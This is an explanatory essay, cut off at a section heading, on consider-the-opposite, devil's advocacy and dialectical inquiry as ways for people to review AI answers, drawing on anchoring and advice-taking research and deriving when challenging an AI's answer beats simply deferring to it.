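# Consider-the-opposite and devil's advocacy in the oversight of AI systems

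## Anchoring on an AI's answer, and what a challenge to it must achieve

Consider-the-opposite and devil's advocacy are techniques to keep people from relying too heavily on the first answer that comes up. Psychologists studied consider-the-opposite as a way to correct individual judgment, and management researchers studied devil's advocacy as a way for groups to test a plan. Both might also help people check answers from AI systems, which they increasingly have to do, because a person who checks an answer tends to shift their own judgment towards it.

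Suppose a furniture supplier emails a hotel offering 200 chairs at £40 each, with delivery in May. The hotel replies, "Agreed, but we need them in April", and hears nothing more. A manager with no legal training asks an AI whether the two firms have a contract. The AI says yes, arguing that they agreed on the goods and the price and that the delivery date is a detail. The manager, who must now accept or reject that answer, is the *reviewer*, the person or AI system that judges whether an AI's answer is right.

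In *consider-the-opposite*, the manager is told to think of reasons the answer might be wrong before judging it. For example, a reply that changes the date might not count as acceptance, or the supplier's silence might matter. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, traced several biases in social judgment to people's failure to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) applied the idea to numbers, where it means listing reasons a suggested figure is inappropriate. The reviewer does this alone, so the exercise is limited by the objections they can think of.

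In *devil's advocacy*, the manager assigns a colleague or a second AI system to criticise the answer, whatever that critic believes. The critic might object that the AI gave no reason for calling the date a detail, and that the date would matter to a hotel due to open in April. Devil's advocacy does not include offering a rival answer.

*Dialectical inquiry*, unlike devil's advocacy, sets a full counter-proposal, built on opposed assumptions, against the original. Here the counter-proposal would be that the date was essential to the hotel, so its reply was a new offer, which the supplier never accepted, and no contract exists. The method comes from corporate planning. Mason (1969), in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*, argued that a good planning technique should expose the assumptions under a plan and also suggest better ones. A devil's advocate can stop after exposing them.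 The two methods differ less on a yes-or-no question, because any argument that weakens "yes" supports "no". The remaining difference is that the author of a counter-proposal has to commit to assumptions that the manager can attack.

Two related terms differ from these. *Authentic dissent* is disagreement from someone who really holds the opposing view, such as a colleague who read the emails and thinks the AI got it wrong. *Two-sided presentation* means showing the reviewer arguments or evidence for each possible answer, whether or not anyone has been arguing.

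Any of these becomes an *oversight protocol* when someone adopts it as the fixed procedure for reviewing the output of an AI system, often one more capable than the reviewer. Research on such procedures is called scalable oversight, which Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, describe as the problem of giving human feedback effectively to models that may surpass humans. Much of that research concerns debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. The manager's situation is simpler, because one model has given one answer and a person must accept or reject it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats this situation as common once a system is in use. The more elaborate protocols have mostly stayed in research, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026)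 reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Anchors that carry information

*Anchoring* is the pull of a judgment towards a value or answer seen beforehand. The classic demonstration is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Participants watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then gave their own estimate by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25% in the group that started from 10 and 45% in the group that started from 65, so more than a third of the random 55-point difference between the starting numbers carried through to the estimates. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

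People can also anchor on a number they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman also gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. The students seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted too little from there, although psychologists have rival theories of what causes anchoring in general.

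The wheel carried no information about the United Nations, so every point of movement towards its number was a mistake. An AI's answer is evidence. A reviewer who moves towards it may be doing exactly the right thing, and the question becomes how far to move. For numerical estimates there is a standard result. Suppose the reviewer's own estimate and the AI's are both unbiased, with independent errors whose variances are $\sigma_R^2$ and $\sigma_A^2$. The weighted average with the smallest expected squared error gives the AI's figure the weight

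$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_A^2}.$$

If the reviewer and the AI are equally accurate, the right weight on the AI's answer is one half. If the AI's error variance is a quarter of the reviewer's, the right weight is four fifths, and a reviewer who moved only a third of the way toward the AI's answer would be giving it too little weight.

Researchers who study how people use advice measure the distance moved with the *weight of advice*:

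$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{initial estimate}}$$

Someone who starts at 20, sees advice of 40 and ends at 30 has a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means no movement and 1 means complete adoption. A negative weight means the person moved away from the advice, and a weight above 1 means they overshot it. The formula is undefined when the initial estimate equals the advice. Many researchers cut off values outside the range from 0 to 1, which can distort the average.

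Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured this kind of pull in 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in an image of tissue were tumour cells, a task they do in their work because genetic tests on a sample need a minimum share of tumour cells to be reliable. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same 20 with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working cell detector, highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially off on the rest.

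Experts gave the AI's figure an average weight of 0.51. This normalised variant of the weight of advice divides the distance the expert moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the AI's figure. It always falls between 0 and 1 but ignores direction. An expert who starts at 20, sees 40 and moves down to 10 scores 0.25 on it, against −0.5 on the ordinary formula. A regression gave similar results, with a coefficient of 0.55 on the expert's own earlier estimate and 0.44 on the AI's. Time pressure from a countdown raised the normalised weight from 0.48 to 0.54 and the regression coefficient on the AI's figure from 0.41 to 0.48. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

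The 0.5 figure alone is not enough to judge whether the experts relied too much on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier work in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice, and they also cite the view that about 50% is reasonable when the advice is independent and well meant. The AI did help on average. The mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But the AI did net harm when the researchers counted only whether an estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one common test and therefore the point where the estimate can change a decision. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgments, an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side with the AI, while in 29 an expert who had been wrong switched to the correct side.

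The study's design also makes the AI's pull look somewhat larger than it probably was. The AI round always came second, and there was no second round without the AI for comparison. Experts' estimates vary from one attempt to the next, and a fresh estimate and a decent AI's figure will both tend to lie near the truth. Some movement from a poor first estimate towards the AI's figure would therefore have happened without the AI. The same caution applies to a more encouraging result in the appendix. The coefficient on the AI's figure was 0.74 when the AI was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Part of that gap may reflect real skill at telling good advice from bad, but part must come from poor first estimates that would have improved on a second attempt anyway.

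### Two ways to be wrong about an AI

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how experimenters score such behaviour. *Over-reliance* means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. The older terms for these in automation are misuse and disuse. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) stresses that either can make outcomes worse.

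Some researchers use a narrower sense of over-reliance. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) require that the person was right at first and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. They argue that if the person and the AI made the same mistake independently, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. The 38 harmful switches among the pathologists fit this sense. Applying it needs an initial answer, which 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected before showing the advice. The manager with the two emails never gave one, so only the broad sense is usable for a review task like that.

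Rosbach and colleagues report a figure of 7% for automation bias, which is 38 of all 560 assisted judgments. That total includes the many judgments where the AI was on the correct side and no such error was possible. To find how often reviewers are misled by a wrong answer, one has to divide by the number of wrong answers.

A technique that changes these two error rates can do so in two quite different ways. Imagine that each AI answer strikes the reviewer as more or less convincing. Right answers strike the reviewer as more convincing on average, but the two groups overlap. *Discrimination* is the reviewer's ability to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, which here means how far apart the groups lie. The *acceptance threshold* is how convincing an answer must seem before the reviewer accepts it. Raising the threshold cuts over-reliance and adds under-reliance. Better discrimination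 can reduce both. Signal detection theory, which comes from research on perception, measures discrimination as

$$d' = z(\text{share of wrong answers rejected}) - z(\text{share of right answers rejected}),$$

where $z$ converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give a clear case of the threshold moving alone. Five language models acted as reviewers, judging restaurant recommendations, half of them wrong, against a set of customer reviews. The researchers varied how detailed an account of its own checking came with each recommendation. When the customer reviews weren't labelled with the restaurant they described, accuracy fell from 80% with no account to 70% with the most detailed ones. The models caught practically every wrong recommendation throughout, and $d'$ showed no decline. The share of *right*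 recommendations they rejected rose from 39% to 60%. The errors were easy to catch, so the experiment had little room to show an improvement in discrimination, but it does show that a reviewer can become more suspicious and less accurate without getting worse at telling right from wrong.

### When a challenge pays

A reviewer's accuracy should also be compared with the *deference baseline*, the accuracy the reviewer would get by always accepting the AI's answer, which equals the AI's own accuracy. Reviewers can easily fall below it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had 192 people answer difficult two-answer questions, first alone and then after conversing with a language model. By design, the model's own answer was right on three out of four questions. Participants went from 55% correct alone to 71% with the model's help, still below the 75% they would have reached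 by always accepting its answer.

For a question with two possible answers, simple bookkeeping gives the condition under which a challenge to the AI's answer improves on review without one. Let the AI be right with probability $p$. Suppose the reviewer, unaided by any challenge, accepts a share $a$ of the AI's right answers and a share $b$ of its wrong ones. Because rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one, the reviewer's accuracy is

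$$pa+(1-p)(1-b).$$

Now add a challenge. It leads the reviewer to correct an extra share $g$ of the AI's wrong answers, so that $b$ falls by $g$, and to lose an extra share $l$ of its right answers, so that $a$ falls by $l$. Accuracy changes by $(1-p)g-pl$. The challenge pays only if

$$(1-p)g>pl, \quad\text{that is,}\quad g>\frac{p}{1-p}\,l.$$

$g$ must exceed $3l$ if the AI is right 75% of the time, $9l$ if it is right 90% of the time, and $99l$ if it is right 99% of the time. Since $g$ cannot be larger than 1, even a challenge that exposed every error of the 99% AI would do more harm than good if it also led the reviewer to abandon slightly more than 1% of the right answers.

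This result is arithmetic, not an experimental finding. The values of $g$ and $l$ for a particular technique and kind of reviewer have to come from experiments.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly the condition becomes restrictive. Without a challenge, a reviewer accepts 90% of the AI's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. With a challenge, these shares drop to 70% and 30%. Discrimination barely changes ($d'$ goes from 1.03 to 1.05), so nearly all of the change comes from a higher acceptance threshold. The challenge corrects an extra 30% of the AI's errors and loses an extra 20% of its right answers, a ratio of 1.5.

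| AI's accuracy (deference baseline) | Ratio of g to l needed | Reviewer's accuracy without the challenge | Reviewer's accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 70% | 70% |
| 75% | 3 | 77.5% | 70% |
| 90% | 9 | 85% | 70% |
| 99% | 99 | 89.5% | 70% |

When the AI is right 60% of the time, the challenge leaves the reviewer's overall accuracy unchanged. When the AI is right 75% of the time, a reviewer who was more accurate than the AI before the challenge would do better to defer to it afterward. An experimenter who tested the same challenge only on the AI's mistakes would see the reviewer's accuracy rise from 40% to 70% and might well call the challenge a success.

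A challenge can improve on unchallenged review and still leave the reviewer below the deference baseline, so the table separates the two comparisons. With the 90% AI, the reviewer starts five points below the baseline, so a challenge that gained three points would satisfy the inequality but leave the reviewer two points less accurate than accepting every answer. The two comparisons are equivalent when the reviewer's accuracy without the challenge equals the deference baseline. This is always true of a reviewer who would otherwise have accepted every answer, and it would be true of the made-up reviewer if the AI were right 80% of the time.

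All this treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, which they often aren't. If a wrong answer that gets through does harm $C_w$ and a right answer thrown out does harm $C_r$, the condition becomes $(1-p)\,g\,C_w>p\,l\,C_r$. When a missed error is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a challenge to the 90% AI needs only $g>l$. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) likewise notes that the best threshold depends on the odds of true to false statements and on how bad each error is, so a reviewer can be too lenient or too suspicious for the stakes. Chen and colleagues calculated from their own data that, with equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations, the detailed accounts removed the last 1.4% of missed errors and added 21 points of false alarms, which would be worth it only if a missed error were about fifteen times as bad as a false alarm.

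$p$ is the AI system's accuracy on the questions that a given reviewer faces, so it varies with those questions. An AI that is right 99% of the time overall may be right 60% of the time on some recognisable group of questions, where a challenge has far less to overcome. Those will often be the harder questions, and the reviewer may also be worse at finding the error in them. Having more than two possible answers also makes it harder for a challenge to succeed, because a reviewer who rightly rejects the AI's answer can still pick another wrong one, and only cases that end on the right answer count towards $g$.

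When the AI is highly accurate, then, general doubt can correct wrong answers only by losing many right ones. To raise $g$ far above $l$, a challenge has to produce stronger objections to wrong answers than to right ones, and the reviewer has to notice the difference. The manager could probably write down three reasons against the AI's "yes" whether or not the hotel has a contract.

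## The case for listing reasons against an answer

People who recommend the exercise think that someone with an answer in front of them searches memory for facts that fit it, finds a few, and stops. Facts that count against the answer may be in memory too, but the person never looks for them. In the hotel case, the AI's "yes" would remind the manager of the word "Agreed" and the matching price, while the silence after the last email might never come to mind. On this view the manager is neither lazy nor dishonest, so an instruction to try harder or be fair would do less good than an instruction to look for facts against the answer. Lord and colleagues credit Francis Bacon with first noticing this failure.

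The theory predicts that asking people for reasons against an answer will change their judgments, but asking for reasons in its favour will not, because they already have those reasons.

### Confidence and the missing reasons

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, tested the prediction on overconfidence. When people answer general-knowledge questions, they usually overestimate how likely they are to be right. In earlier studies, people were right about 75% of the time when they gave an answer a 90% chance of being correct, and wrong about 20% of the time when they said they were certain.

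In Koriat and colleagues' first experiment, volunteers answered ten two-option questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and estimated the probability that each answer was right, from 50% to 100%. For ten more questions, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each option, including vague memories and gut feelings, and rated how strong each reason was. The analysis covered the answers of 68 people.

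The second experiment required less of its 200 participants. They answered 30 questions as usual. On 30 more, they picked an answer and then, depending on their group, wrote the best reason supporting it, the best reason contradicting it, or one of each, before stating their confidence. The table shows each group's figures for the ordinary questions, then for the questions with reasons. Calibration error is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right at that level of confidence, so lower is better.

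| What people wrote | Share right | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both options | 62.9% → 66.9% | 72.0% → 69.7% | 9.1 → 2.8 | 0.022 → 0.005 |
| One supporting reason | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One contradicting reason | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
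| One of each | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Listing all the reasons cut overconfidence by more than two thirds. Four points of the drop came from people getting more answers right and 2.3 from lower confidence, but only the fall in confidence was statistically significant. So the experiment is good evidence that people judged their answers more realistically, but weaker evidence that the answers improved.

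Writing one contradicting reason significantly improved calibration, while writing one supporting reason had almost no effect, as the theory predicts. People found contradicting reasons surprisingly hard to write, and 11 of the 66 people asked for one wrote only or mostly supporting reasons instead. Koriat and colleagues excluded those 11 from the main analysis, but the improvement remained when they were included.

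The group that wrote one supporting and one contradicting reason did not improve significantly, which Koriat and colleagues had not expected. They noted that this group's contradicting reasons often only qualified the supporting ones, and suggested that writing even one supporting reason may be enough to trigger the bias. Another 44 people gave a reason for each option before choosing, and they didn't improve either. Still, calibration error fell by the same 0.006 whether people wrote one reason of each kind or only a contradicting reason, so the evidence for a difference between those two groups is much weaker than "one worked and the other failed" would suggest.

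More worryingly, in the first experiment, people's confidence in an answer rose with the strength of the first reason for it (a correlation of 0.66). Their confidence was unrelated to the strength of the first reason against it (−0.02) or of the first reason for the other option (0.00). Writing contrary reasons still improved calibration. Koriat and colleagues suggest that the task makes people less sure in general, while they continue to judge how sure to be about each question from the reasons supporting their answer.

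That would make a reviewer accept fewer answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A weak objection to a right answer would lower the reviewer's confidence as much as a decisive objection to a wrong one. The experiment's closest measure of this ability is resolution, which reflects how well different levels of confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. Resolution doubled from 0.009 to 0.018, but the change wasn't significant, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the ability improved.

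A general loss of confidence also helps only people who were too confident. These questions were hard, and people got about 63% of them right without help. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, overconfidence is greatest when accuracy is near chance and shrinks as accuracy rises to 80%. Above that, people are often underconfident, and more doubt would make their calibration worse. The exercise doesn't always help with difficult predictions either. Lawyers' calibration did not improve when they gave reasons why they might miss their goals in their own cases.

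### Why telling people to be fair is not enough

Lord and colleagues compared consider-the-opposite with the more obvious remedy of asking people to be fair. They built on an earlier experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder. Evidence on either side left both groups more convinced of what they already believed.

Stafford (2017), in *How to overcome bias*, describes two instructions that Lord and colleagues added to their original experiment. One group had to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", like a judge or juror. The other had to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The first group showed the same bias as the original participants. The group who considered the opposite did not rate the studies they agreed with as better, and their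 views did not become more extreme.

A second experiment dealt with impressions of personality, where people tend to test a hunch about someone by looking for evidence that fits it. Here too, drawing attention to the opposite possibility corrected more bias than appealing to fairness, whether through explicit instructions or through materials that made that possibility easier to notice. Lord and colleagues call the appeal to fairness more "demand-laden", meaning that it put more pressure on participants to give the result the experimenter wanted. If participants had only wanted to please the experimenter, the appeal to fairness should have corrected more bias than drawing attention to the opposite possibility did.

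Unlike listing objections, following the death-penalty instruction means applying a consistent standard, which a person can do without knowing any facts on the other side. The manager could ask whether the AI's short argument would have seemed thorough if it had concluded that there was no contract. That might suit a reviewer who knows little law. But someone can hold every study to the same poor standard, and the experiment measured bias; nobody could mark the participants' conclusions right or wrong.

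### Anchors and counter-arguments

*Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) applies a version of the theory, the *selective accessibility model*, to numerical estimates. Suppose someone is asked whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks. They first consider whether it costs exactly that, which brings to mind facts that fit, such as the price of a Mercedes. Those facts then come to mind most easily when they estimate the price, so their estimate is too close to 40,000.

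Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, describe evidence for the middle step. People who had just compared Germany's average temperature with 5°C were quicker to recognise words such as "cold" and "snow", while those who had compared it with 20°C were quicker to recognise words such as "hot" and "sun".

If anchoring works this way, a warning should do little good, because it supplies none of the missing facts. Mussweiler and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people were just as anchored when told which way the anchor would pull them.

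To test the use of counter-arguments outside the laboratory, an experimenter took a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to 60 car mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years in the trade, and asked what it was worth. He told half of them he thought it should sell for about 2,800 marks, and the other half about 5,000. He also told half of each group that a friend thought this price was too low (or, for 5,000 marks, too high), and asked them for arguments against the price.

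Without that question, the mean estimates were 2,520 marks after the low anchor and 3,563 after the high one, a gap of 1,043. With the question, they were 2,783 and 3,130, a gap of 347. Asking experts who had the car in front of them for counter-arguments seems to have removed two thirds of the anchoring effect. But each of the four groups had only 15 people, so the exact fraction is uncertain.

Experts who gave counter-arguments had also heard that the customer's friend disagreed with the anchor, and some of the change in their estimates may be due to that opinion. Mussweiler and colleagues discuss a different possibility, that experts gave high estimates to avoid insulting the customer and felt free to be frank once he asked for objections. They reply that politeness can't explain why estimates also rose after the low anchor. That is a good reply about politeness, but the friend's opinion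 would have raised those estimates too. They also point out that experts who gave more arguments against the high price tended to give lower estimates, but that correlation (−0.39) fell short of conventional significance, and they found no reliable correlation after the low anchor.

In their second study, which left out the friend, 31 students estimated the chance that Chancellor Kohl would win the next German election and the chance that Oskar Lafontaine would be a candidate in it. Before each estimate, they compared the chance with 20% or 80%, which the researchers said had been picked at random. One group listed three arguments that the event would happen, another listed three that it wouldn't, and a third listed none. Arguments in favour raised the estimates by about half a standard deviation, and arguments against lowered them by about as much. The gap between estimates made after the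 high anchor and those made after the low one did not change significantly.

Students who saw 80% and then argued that the event would happen gave higher estimates than students who saw 80% and made no argument, so the anchor can't already have brought all those arguments to mind. This fits badly with the prediction that reasons in favour of an answer change nothing. In Chapman and Johnson's experiments, however, prompts to think of features unlike the anchor reduced its pull and prompts to think of features like it had no effect, as the theory predicts.

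The German study had only ten or eleven students in each group, too few to settle the disagreement. If its result holds, though, listing arguments shifts an estimate without removing the anchor's effect. The shift offsets that effect when the two are in opposite directions. Listing reasons against a figure would therefore shift a reviewer's estimate away from it even if the figure were correct.

### How much anchoring counter-reasons remove

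Larger bodies of evidence support the claim that debiasing techniques reduce anchoring. Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pooled 2,601 effects and found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which remained large after adjustment for publication bias. Effects tended to be smaller where experimenters had used a debiasing technique, but this comparison can mislead because the studies also differed in other ways. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* avoids this problem with a preregistered experiment on 1,968 people that deliberately varied the conditions, and debiasing reduced anchoring there as well.

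In *Designing to Debias*, Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues (2020) tested how much bias counter-reasons alone remove, using 1,221 public-sector managers and employees in the UK. Participants set the maximum number of days for answering a citizen's email and rated an employee's performance out of 100. Everyone saw a high or a low number first, and half had to give two reasons why that number was inappropriate.

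In the email task, the gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups was 20.0 days without reasons and 13.8 with them. In the rating task, it was 18.6 points without reasons and 9.8 with them. Listing two reasons reduced the anchoring effect by about 31% in the email task and 47% in the rating task. This is a useful reduction for very little effort, but more than half of the effect remained in both tasks.

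The technique would probably help a reviewer less than it helped participants in these studies. Nagtegaal and colleagues asked participants why the number was too low or why it was too high, which gave them a strong hint by telling them the direction of the error. The car experts also learned the direction, from the friend, although Mussweiler and colleagues say an advantage of considering the opposite is that people needn't know the direction of their bias. A pathologist who sees an AI's estimate of 30% tumour cells has nobody to tell them whether to argue that it is too high or too low.

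The metastudy casts more doubt on the selective accessibility theory than on the technique. Its results fit two rival theories better. According to the older theory of *anchoring and adjustment*, people adjust too little from the anchor, as the students with five seconds to multiply seem to have done. According to the other, a *noise* account, an anchor has more effect when a person's own estimate is more variable. Schley and Weingarten also cite Harris and colleagues (2019) on failures to replicate a key result of selective accessibility theory.

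Some evidence also counts against the adjustment theory. Chapman and Johnson describe an experiment in which anchors distorted answers to the higher-or-lower question itself, before anyone had given an estimate to adjust. A later paper, *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, reports no evidence that people adjust in a single direction away from an anchor.

The dispute affects which remedy is likely to work. If anchored people lack contrary facts, a prompt to list reasons can help only as far as they know some. If they stop adjusting too early, another prompt to keep going might work just as well. If their own estimates are too noisy, learning more about the question, on either side, might help more. Simply thinking more is probably not the answer. Chapman and Johnson found that anchoring got stronger when people had thought about an item's features beforehand, which on their account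 gave them more material to select from in favor of the anchor.

### From less anchoring to more accuracy

A smaller gap between anchored groups doesn't imply better estimates. The public-sector tasks had no right answer to compare estimates with, but an independent expert valued the car at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 if bought from one.

| Anchor | Counter-arguments | Mean estimate | Compared with 3,300 | Compared with 4,500 |
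|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | No | 3,563 | 263 too high | 937 too low |
| 5,000 | Yes | 3,130 | 170 too low | 1,370 too low |
| 2,800 | No | 2,520 | 780 too low | 1,980 too low |
| 2,800 | Yes | 2,783 | 517 too low | 1,717 too low |

Counter-arguments drew the two group averages together, to around 3,000 marks. Both averages moved closer to the selling price. The low-anchor average also moved 263 marks closer to the buying price, but the high-anchor average moved 433 marks further from it, so the estimates became less accurate overall by that measure. Whether counter-arguments improved accuracy therefore depends on which price the experts should have given, and the experimenter asked only for an approximate price.

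Mussweiler and colleagues concede in a note that considering the opposite can spoil an accurate judgment if people correct for an influence that isn't there. The same can happen when the influence is real but points towards the truth, as when an AI is right.

In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) aimed directly at improving accuracy, using a method called *dialectical bootstrapping*. A person makes an estimate, assumes it is wrong, thinks of reasons why, works out what those reasons imply, and makes a second estimate. The final answer is the average of the two, so the person never has to decide which is better.

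Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose an event happened in 1850 and someone first guesses 1800. If the second guess is 1880, the average is 1840 and the error falls from 50 years to 10. If the second guess is 1780, the average is 1790 and the error grows to 60. Write $e_1$ and $e_2$ for the two errors, positive for a guess that is too late and negative for one that is too early. The average beats the first guess when

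$$\left|\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\right|<|e_1|.$$

If both guesses err in the same direction, their average is more accurate than the first guess only if the second is closer to the truth. If they err in opposite directions, the average is an improvement as long as the second is less than three times as far off as the first. So assuming that a first estimate is wrong, and averaging it with a second, can improve accuracy even when the first was closer.

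Herzog and Hertwig asked 101 students to estimate the dates of 40 historical events. According to Jarrett (2009), in *Unleash the crowd within*, accuracy improved by 4.1% when students averaged their first estimate with a second one made after considering why the first might be wrong, compared with 0.3% when they simply guessed again, and 72% of people benefited. Scientific American's *You Know More than You Think* puts the gain from reconsidering at about half the gain from averaging with somebody else's estimate.

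White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, reanalysed the data and concluded that the special instructions were unnecessary. People who simply guess again often repeat their first answer, and those repeats can lower a measure of improvement. For example, if someone repeats more than half of their answers, their median improvement is zero however much their other answers improve. Using measures that don't depend on the number of repeats, White and Antonakis found no difference between the two groups. They suggest that people may have some sense of when they can't improve on a first answer, and leave it alone unless told to change it.

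Herzog and Hertwig (2013) responded in the same journal, listing several studies in which averaging a person's own estimates improved accuracy. Both sides accept that averaging helps. It is still unclear whether assuming the first estimate is wrong adds anything, and a 4.1% gain that depends on the choice of measure is weak evidence that it does.

Even if the gain is real, it doesn't carry over to the manager's task. A second guess at a date can improve the average even when it is further from the correct date than the first guess, but "contract" and "no contract" can't be averaged. The manager has to keep the AI's answer or drop it, and if doubts lead the manager to drop a right answer, nothing offsets that error.

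### Which reasons, and how many

Hirt and Markman (1995) argued that considering any plausible alternative, not just the opposite, reduces bias because it starts people thinking about further possibilities. In the hotel case, the manager might ask whether there is a contract for delivery in April, a possibility that neither the AI's argument nor a flat "no" includes. Considering alternatives should matter more for open questions, such as a diagnosis, where many answers are possible and none has a single opposite.

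Asking for too many reasons can stop the method from working. Nagtegaal and colleagues cite an experiment by Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) on hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one had known how it would turn out. Asking for two reasons reduced the bias but asking for ten did not, probably because people who struggle to find objections conclude that the original answer was right. Nagtegaal and colleagues asked for two reasons in their own prompt because most of the six people they tried it on slowed down at the third.

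The difficulty of finding objections could also help a reviewer judge an answer. The car experts produced an average of 2.67 arguments against the 5,000-mark price but only 1.33 against the 2,800-mark price, which was much closer to what they thought the car was worth. If wrong answers are easier to object to than right ones, then how hard a reviewer has to search is some evidence of whether the answer is right. Asking for ten reasons would remove that evidence, because almost everyone would struggle to find ten, whatever the answer.

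Reviewers probably wouldn't use the signal without help, because the people in Koriat and colleagues' first experiment ignored the strength of their own contrary reasons. The car experts also had years of experience to draw on. Experimenters have since tried similar prompts on people judging AI advice, who may know much less about the question than the system does. If such a reviewer finds no good objection, the answer may be right, or the reviewer may know too little to see what is wrong with it. In the second case, someone else would have to raise the objection.

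## The case for assigning someone to argue against a group's plan

Often someone in a group knows the missing objection but keeps quiet. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, lists what tends to go wrong when groups try to agree without a set procedure. Some members talk much more than others, the group chooses before it has explored alternatives, and nobody examines the ideas critically. Psychologists call the extreme form *groupthink*, where members want harmony so badly that they stop criticising the plan. Each may have private doubts and assume from the silence that the others have none.

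An assigned critic has less reason to stay silent, because colleagues know that criticism is part of the job and have less cause to take it as disloyalty or a personal attack. The role should also make criticism more thorough. A volunteer can raise one doubt, get a confident reply and drop the subject, while an assigned critic has to go through the whole plan. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies authentic dissent, says the role appeals to people because they want the wider search and extra alternatives that dissent stimulates without the conflict and dislike that come with it.

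The role is much older than management research. The Catholic Church once assigned an official, known as the devil's advocate, to argue against declaring a candidate a saint. Callard, in *The Devil's Advocate's Advocate*, makes a philosophical case for the role. Some remedies for bias bypass the group's thinking altogether, so the group can't fully own the conclusion. A devil's advocate counters bias within the group's deliberation. A reviewer who accepts every answer an AI gives loses the same kind of ownership, even when accepting every answer would be the most accurate policy.

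### Two procedures for one plan

Suppose the hotel's managers plan to open in April and start taking bookings now. They assume that the chairs will arrive in time, that the staff will be ready, and that opening later would lose them the spring conference business. The two techniques would apply to this plan as follows.

| Stage | Devil's advocacy | Dialectical inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The managers write the plan and present it. | The managers write the plan and set out its assumptions. |
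| Challenge | A critic attacks it. The supplier never confirmed April, the training schedule has no slack, and nobody has worked out the cost of refunds if the opening slips. | A second team starts from opposite assumptions: the chairs will be late, the staff need longer, and complaints from early guests would cost more than the lost conferences. It writes a counter-plan to open in June. |
| Response | The managers consider the criticisms. | The two sides debate, and each shows how the same facts support its plan. |
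| Decision | The managers keep, change or drop the plan. | The managers make a new plan, perhaps opening the bedrooms in April and the conference rooms in June. |

*A Study of Comparative Effectiveness of Problem-Solving Technologies* (Chanin, Wulwick and Shapiro, 1984) describes stages close to those of devil's advocacy. A planning group presents its plan to a management meeting, the managers criticise it, and a final plan follows. Dialectical inquiry takes more work because somebody has to build a second plan that people could carry out.

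The debate is supposed to show that the facts don't settle the matter. A manager who takes the supplier's silence as consent will count it in favour of April, while one who takes it as a warning will count it in favour of June. Once both have said so, they can see that they disagree about what the silence means and phone the supplier.

Experimenters usually compare these techniques with one of two alternatives. In the *expert approach*, people receive an expert's plan and nobody challenges it. In the *consensus approach*, a group talks until its members agree, and nobody is assigned to object. The expert approach is closer to the situation of someone reviewing an AI's answer alone.

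### The dispute over the counter-plan

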